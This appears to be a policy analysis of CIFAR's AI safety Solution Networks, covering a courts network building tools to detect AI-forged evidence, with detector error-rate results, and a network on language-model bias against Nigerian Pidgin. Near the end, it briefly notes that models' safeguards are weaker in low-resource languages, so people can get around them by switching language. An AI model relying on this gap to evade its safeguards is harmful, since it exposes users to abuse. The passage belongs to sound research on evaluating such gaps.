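The case for a network is that some work can't be divided into separate grants. A tool for detecting fake evidence is of little use to a court until someone has worked out what a judge may do with the result, and lawyers need to know what the tool can detect to work that out. With separate grants, a computer scientist and a law professor would probably each write a good paper without producing a tool that a court could use.

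But a network's members have to share the award. Split equally among six people, $350,000 a year is about $58,000 each, less than the $70,000 a year available to a second-cohort Catalyst project with a single lead. Under the formula, most members get only $25,000. If they all spend it on their own students, CIFAR will have funded six small, separate projects. Putting more of the money into shared costs would make the large award easier to justify.

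Some Catalyst teams are also trying to get tools into use. CIPHER, a first-cohort project, is developing a system that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference, and the team plans to deploy it through a global network of civil society organizations. If the team succeeds after a $100,000 grant, the case for spending seven times as much on a network will look weaker. If it builds a working system but can't afford to deploy it, that would be a good argument for larger awards.

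CIFAR could also use the small grants to find candidates for the large ones. Ten grants followed by two networks for the most promising prototypes would cost the same $2.4 million, and each network would start with a working prototype. This was impossible in 2025 because the network deadline fell seven weeks before CIFAR announced the first Catalyst grants.

The drawback is that the first Catalyst grants were due to end around the middle of 2026, only about nine months before the March 2027 cutoff for starting a two-year network. CIFAR took more than eight months from the 2025 call to the awards, so it would have to choose much faster or ask the government for an extension.

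## What the first two networks set out to build, and how to judge them

The two existing networks are just over halfway through their two years and should finish in late 2027. The courts network has released software and test data, but not yet a tool that a court could use. The dialect network has published very little.

### Forged exhibits and invented citations

Ebrahim Bagheri and Maura Grossman direct the courts network, Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content. It deals with fake evidence, such as images and videos, and with legal documents containing false material generated by a language model. In the US case Mata v. Avianca, for example, a court received plausible citations to decisions that did not exist.

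*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports that a California court rejected an AI-generated video presented as showing a real witness, and penalized its submission. When fakes are easy to make, it is also easier to dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, a problem legal scholars call the "liar's dividend".

Forensic experts can examine a suspicious file, but they are slow and expensive. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* warns that the system "could slow to a crawl" if every disputed voicemail or screenshot needed an investigation. Commercial detectors are cheaper, but Grossman considers them opaque and largely unreliable. In paNOW's *Real or fake?* (2025), she says they often produce false positives and are biased against non-native English speakers.

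The team plans a free, open-source tool for judges, clerks and people who represent themselves in court. Grossman often mentions family court, where people make fakes with their phones and free software. In Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, she describes helping a judge there decide whether someone has altered "a simple recording". She doesn't expect to stop the most sophisticated forgers.

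The team's advisory board includes judges and groups that support self-represented litigants. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* now lists a seventh team member, Mathias Lécuyer, who was on the program's Research Council when CIFAR announced it. CIFAR doesn't explain there why the team exceeds the usual limit of six, or say whether he is still on the council.

### Why the tool must report its own uncertainty

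Grossman wants the tool to report a confidence level and the reasons for it. A plain "real" or "fake" would mislead a judge, because most of what a fairly accurate detector flags as fake can still be real.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that courts in one province receive 10,000 photographs in a year, of which 100 are forged. A detector that catches 90 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine photos would flag 90 forgeries and 495 genuine photos. Only about 15 percent of the flagged photos would be forged, so a judge who treated a flag as proof would usually be wrong. For even half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9 percent of genuine photos.

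The same detector's flags are much more reliable if courts use it only on photos that someone already has good reason to doubt. Suppose 300 of 1,000 such photos are forged. The detector flags 270 of the forgeries and 35 genuine photos, so 89 percent of its flags are correct. The tool would probably be more useful for checking disputed exhibits than for screening everything, although parties might then dispute genuine photos to get them checked.

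This makes it hard to give a single confidence figure. If developers calibrate the tool on a set of test images that is half fakes, it will be overconfident in a court where fakes are rare. One alternative is a likelihood ratio, which forensic scientists often use. In the invented example, the detector is 18 times as likely to flag a forged photo as a genuine one (90 percent divided by 5 percent). The judge can combine that ratio with the other evidence, though many litigants would need help to understand it.

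### What the courts team has released

In June 2026 the team published a toolkit that combines 61 existing detectors (36 for text, 15 for images and 10 for audio) with 22 datasets for testing them. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers usually release detectors with incompatible code and test them in different ways, which makes fair comparison difficult. The toolkit lets a researcher run all the detectors with the same few commands.

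The toolkit is still far from what Grossman described. Users have to write Python code, and it can't yet handle video. Ebrahimi and colleagues also warn against fully automated use where the stakes are high. The toolkit's text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, which doesn't reveal whether a cited case exists. Looking the case up in a legal database would be a much better check.

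The team has also built a test set of 1,505 images that resemble photographic evidence: surveillance frames, dashcam stills and consumer photos. In *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues took 720 authentic images from public datasets and made 785 manipulated ones, mostly with ordinary AI image generators. In 349 of these they changed conditions such as weather or lighting. In another 301 they altered a detail that could matter in court, such as by removing a person or changing the colour of a traffic light. The remaining 135 are complete fabrications.

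They then ran four publicly available detectors on the images, without any extra training:

| Detector | Manipulated images caught | Authentic images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| d3 | 47% | 22% |
| univfd | 34% | 17% |
| drct | 24% | 14% |
| cnnspot | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These results are far too poor for use in court. Among the hypothetical 10,000 photographs, d3 would catch 47 forgeries but wrongly flag about 2,200 genuine photos. About 2 percent of the flagged photos would be forged, compared with 1 percent of all the photos, so a flag would give a judge almost no evidence of forgery. The detector did worst on dashcam images, and it completely failed to detect edits that the researchers had refined by hand in Photoshop.

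The team can probably improve on this by training a detector on similar images, since the developers of these four trained them mostly on images AI-generated from scratch. But detectors struggle with those too. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) tested 16 detection methods on 2.6 million images. The best was 75 percent accurate and the worst 37.5 percent.

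General-purpose AI models make a different kind of error. Tan and colleagues, who are not part of the network, showed 136 members of the public and four AI models real evidence photos and AI-generated versions. People were right 64.8 percent of the time, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. The AI models never called a real photo fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 percent of the fakes from one of those generators. Newer models may do better.

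The test produced no false alarms, which matters in court, but it included only 200 real photos. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or about 150 genuine photos wrongly flagged in the invented caseload. Tan and colleagues recommend combining AI screening with trained human reviewers and records of where a file came from. This makes sense because people and AI models tended to make mistakes on different images, and a reliable record of origin doesn't depend on spotting traces of AI.

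### Why language models misread Pidgin

Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and Blessing Ogbuokiri direct the other network, Mitigating Dialect Bias. Nigerian Pidgin takes many words from English but often uses them differently. "Chop", for example, means "eat", so a language model trained mostly on standard English could mistake a remark about dinner for a threat. Models also have little written Pidgin from which to learn the difference. Lin, Scholman and colleagues, in *Modeling Orthographic Variation Improves NLP Performance for Nigerian Pidgin*, note that Pidgin is traditionally a spoken language with no standard spelling. The few available datasets therefore have inconsistent spellings, which makes models perform worse.

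The consequences could include social media platforms removing harmless posts and automated assessments giving people unfairly low marks. But nobody knows how common such errors are. In a September editorial, *Canadian Leadership for Inclusive AI Governance in the Global South* (Mohanna, Ogbuokiri and Seyyed-Kalantari, 2026), the co-directors and a colleague acknowledge that the extent of AI bias against African varieties of English "remains unknown". Most of the evidence they cite is about African American English.

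A bias benchmark would help measure the problem. One simple design pairs harmless sentences in standard English with Pidgin sentences that mean the same thing. If a model flagged 20 of 1,000 English sentences as toxic and 120 of their Pidgin equivalents (again, invented numbers), it would wrongly flag Pidgin six times as often.

A safety benchmark would test whether a model's safeguards also work in Pidgin. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), by an outside team, reports that the safety behaviour that six models had learned mainly in English did not carry over. The network needs both kinds of test, because otherwise a developer could reduce false accusations just by making a model more permissive in Pidgin, which would expose Pidgin speakers to more real abuse.

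The planned toolkit should test finished products as well as the underlying models. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that existing methods for auditing language models for dialect bias don't transfer easily to chatbots.

A network of citizens in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and the models. They can judge whether a phrase is an insult, a joke or ordinary speech, which most AI developers in Canada can't. The team hasn't said publicly how many people will take part or what happens when they disagree.

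The policy work is still fairly general. In their editorial, Mohanna and colleagues ask Canada to support AI governance in Africa, and they call for dialect benchmarks and training programs. Ogbuokiri also hopes the project will help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada that speak non-standard varieties of English, as Brooks reported at the launch.

The editorial names no dataset and gives no results, and there is no other sign of a public benchmark or prototype. That isn't alarming after one year, since the team has to collect text and get people to label it. CIFAR promised that the team's benchmarks would be the first for Pidgin, but they may not be, because the outside team plans to release its own safety benchmark with 400 prompts in each of English, Yoruba and Pidgin.

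### What would count as success?

Papers and datasets won't be enough for a Solution Network. Four reasonable tests for late 2027 and after are:

| Test | Courts network | Dialect network |
|---|---|---|
| Released tool | A clerk or litigant can use it without writing code, and it handles video | Developers can run the benchmarks and toolkit on their own systems |
| Tested error rates | Published rates of false flags and missed forgeries, on new exhibits of each type | Published gaps between Pidgin and English, before and after correction |
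| Adoption | A court or legal clinic uses it in real disputes, under a written procedure | A developer or platform changes a product because of the results |
| Upkeep | An organization with a budget retests it as new generators appear | An organization with a budget keeps the data and tests current |

Error rates should matter more than adoption when judging the network. If a court started using d3, the network could report the adoption, but people with genuine evidence would suffer.

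The courts team is well placed to measure error rates because it now has a public test set and software to run the tests. It will probably have some kind of usable tool by the end of 2027. Regular use by a court is less likely, judging by how slowly the health networks' tools spread. Neither team has publicly named a court, developer or government body that has agreed to use its product.

The hardest test for the courts network is keeping detection up to date. Yuntian Deng, who works on its technical side, compares detection to "hitting a moving target", because the generators keep improving. Grossman told paNOW that two years is enough for a "minimum viable product" but not a permanent solution, and that she has already thought about needing other funding. Ebrahimi and colleagues promise regular updates to DetectZoo, but without money for staff, those updates will depend on researchers who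 may move on to other projects.

The courts network could also do a lot of good without passing all four tests. If it shows that no available detector is reliable enough, judges will have a good reason to reject a commercial detector's results, which might prevent more injustice than a mediocre tool would.

### Are these the right risks?

Some people worried about advanced AI will think both networks are working on the wrong problems. Fake photos and biased filters hurt people, but a powerful AI system that escaped human control could do far more damage, perhaps irreversibly.

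In February 2025, the program's co-directors said they would start with known and emerging risks, and they linked safety to the adoption of AI. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," Catherine Régis said, according to Lowey. This is a good reason to work on harms that people already notice, but a weaker one for putting off the worst risks. Régis also said that "we need to anticipate and act" before safety problems arise.

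Davidson notes that the program's wider mandate does cover the loss of human control over AI. Its contribution to the Alignment Project addresses that risk, since Government of Canada (2025) describes the project as keeping advanced systems responsive to human oversight.

The federal government has committed far more money to this problem through LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. Canada committed $150 million in September 2026, and Germany added 100 million euros (Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). LawZero (2026) puts the combined commitment at up to $300 million.

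LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to have no memory or goals of its own and to act as a check on other AI models, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. Its new funding will also pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to secure computing power in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

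Canada's $150 million contribution to LawZero is over five times CIFAR's whole $27 million. Adding the two networks' $1.4 million to that contribution would have increased it by less than 1 percent, so it is hard to argue that the networks take much away from work on catastrophic risks. The dialect network may help a little with those risks, because people can get around a model's safeguards by using a language in which the safeguards are weaker.

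The objection is stronger against CIFAR's choice of topics. LawZero is a large bet on one technical approach, which leaves plenty of smaller practical problems for a team of six. CIFAR had one such problem in mind before the call opened. Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*, reported that the networks would tackle longer-term problems, such as how developers, users and regulators can share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems so someone can fix them.

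That would suit a Solution Network well because it needs both technical and legal expertise, has clear users, and would become more valuable as AI systems became more dangerous. But the two streams of the 2025 call left little room for it.
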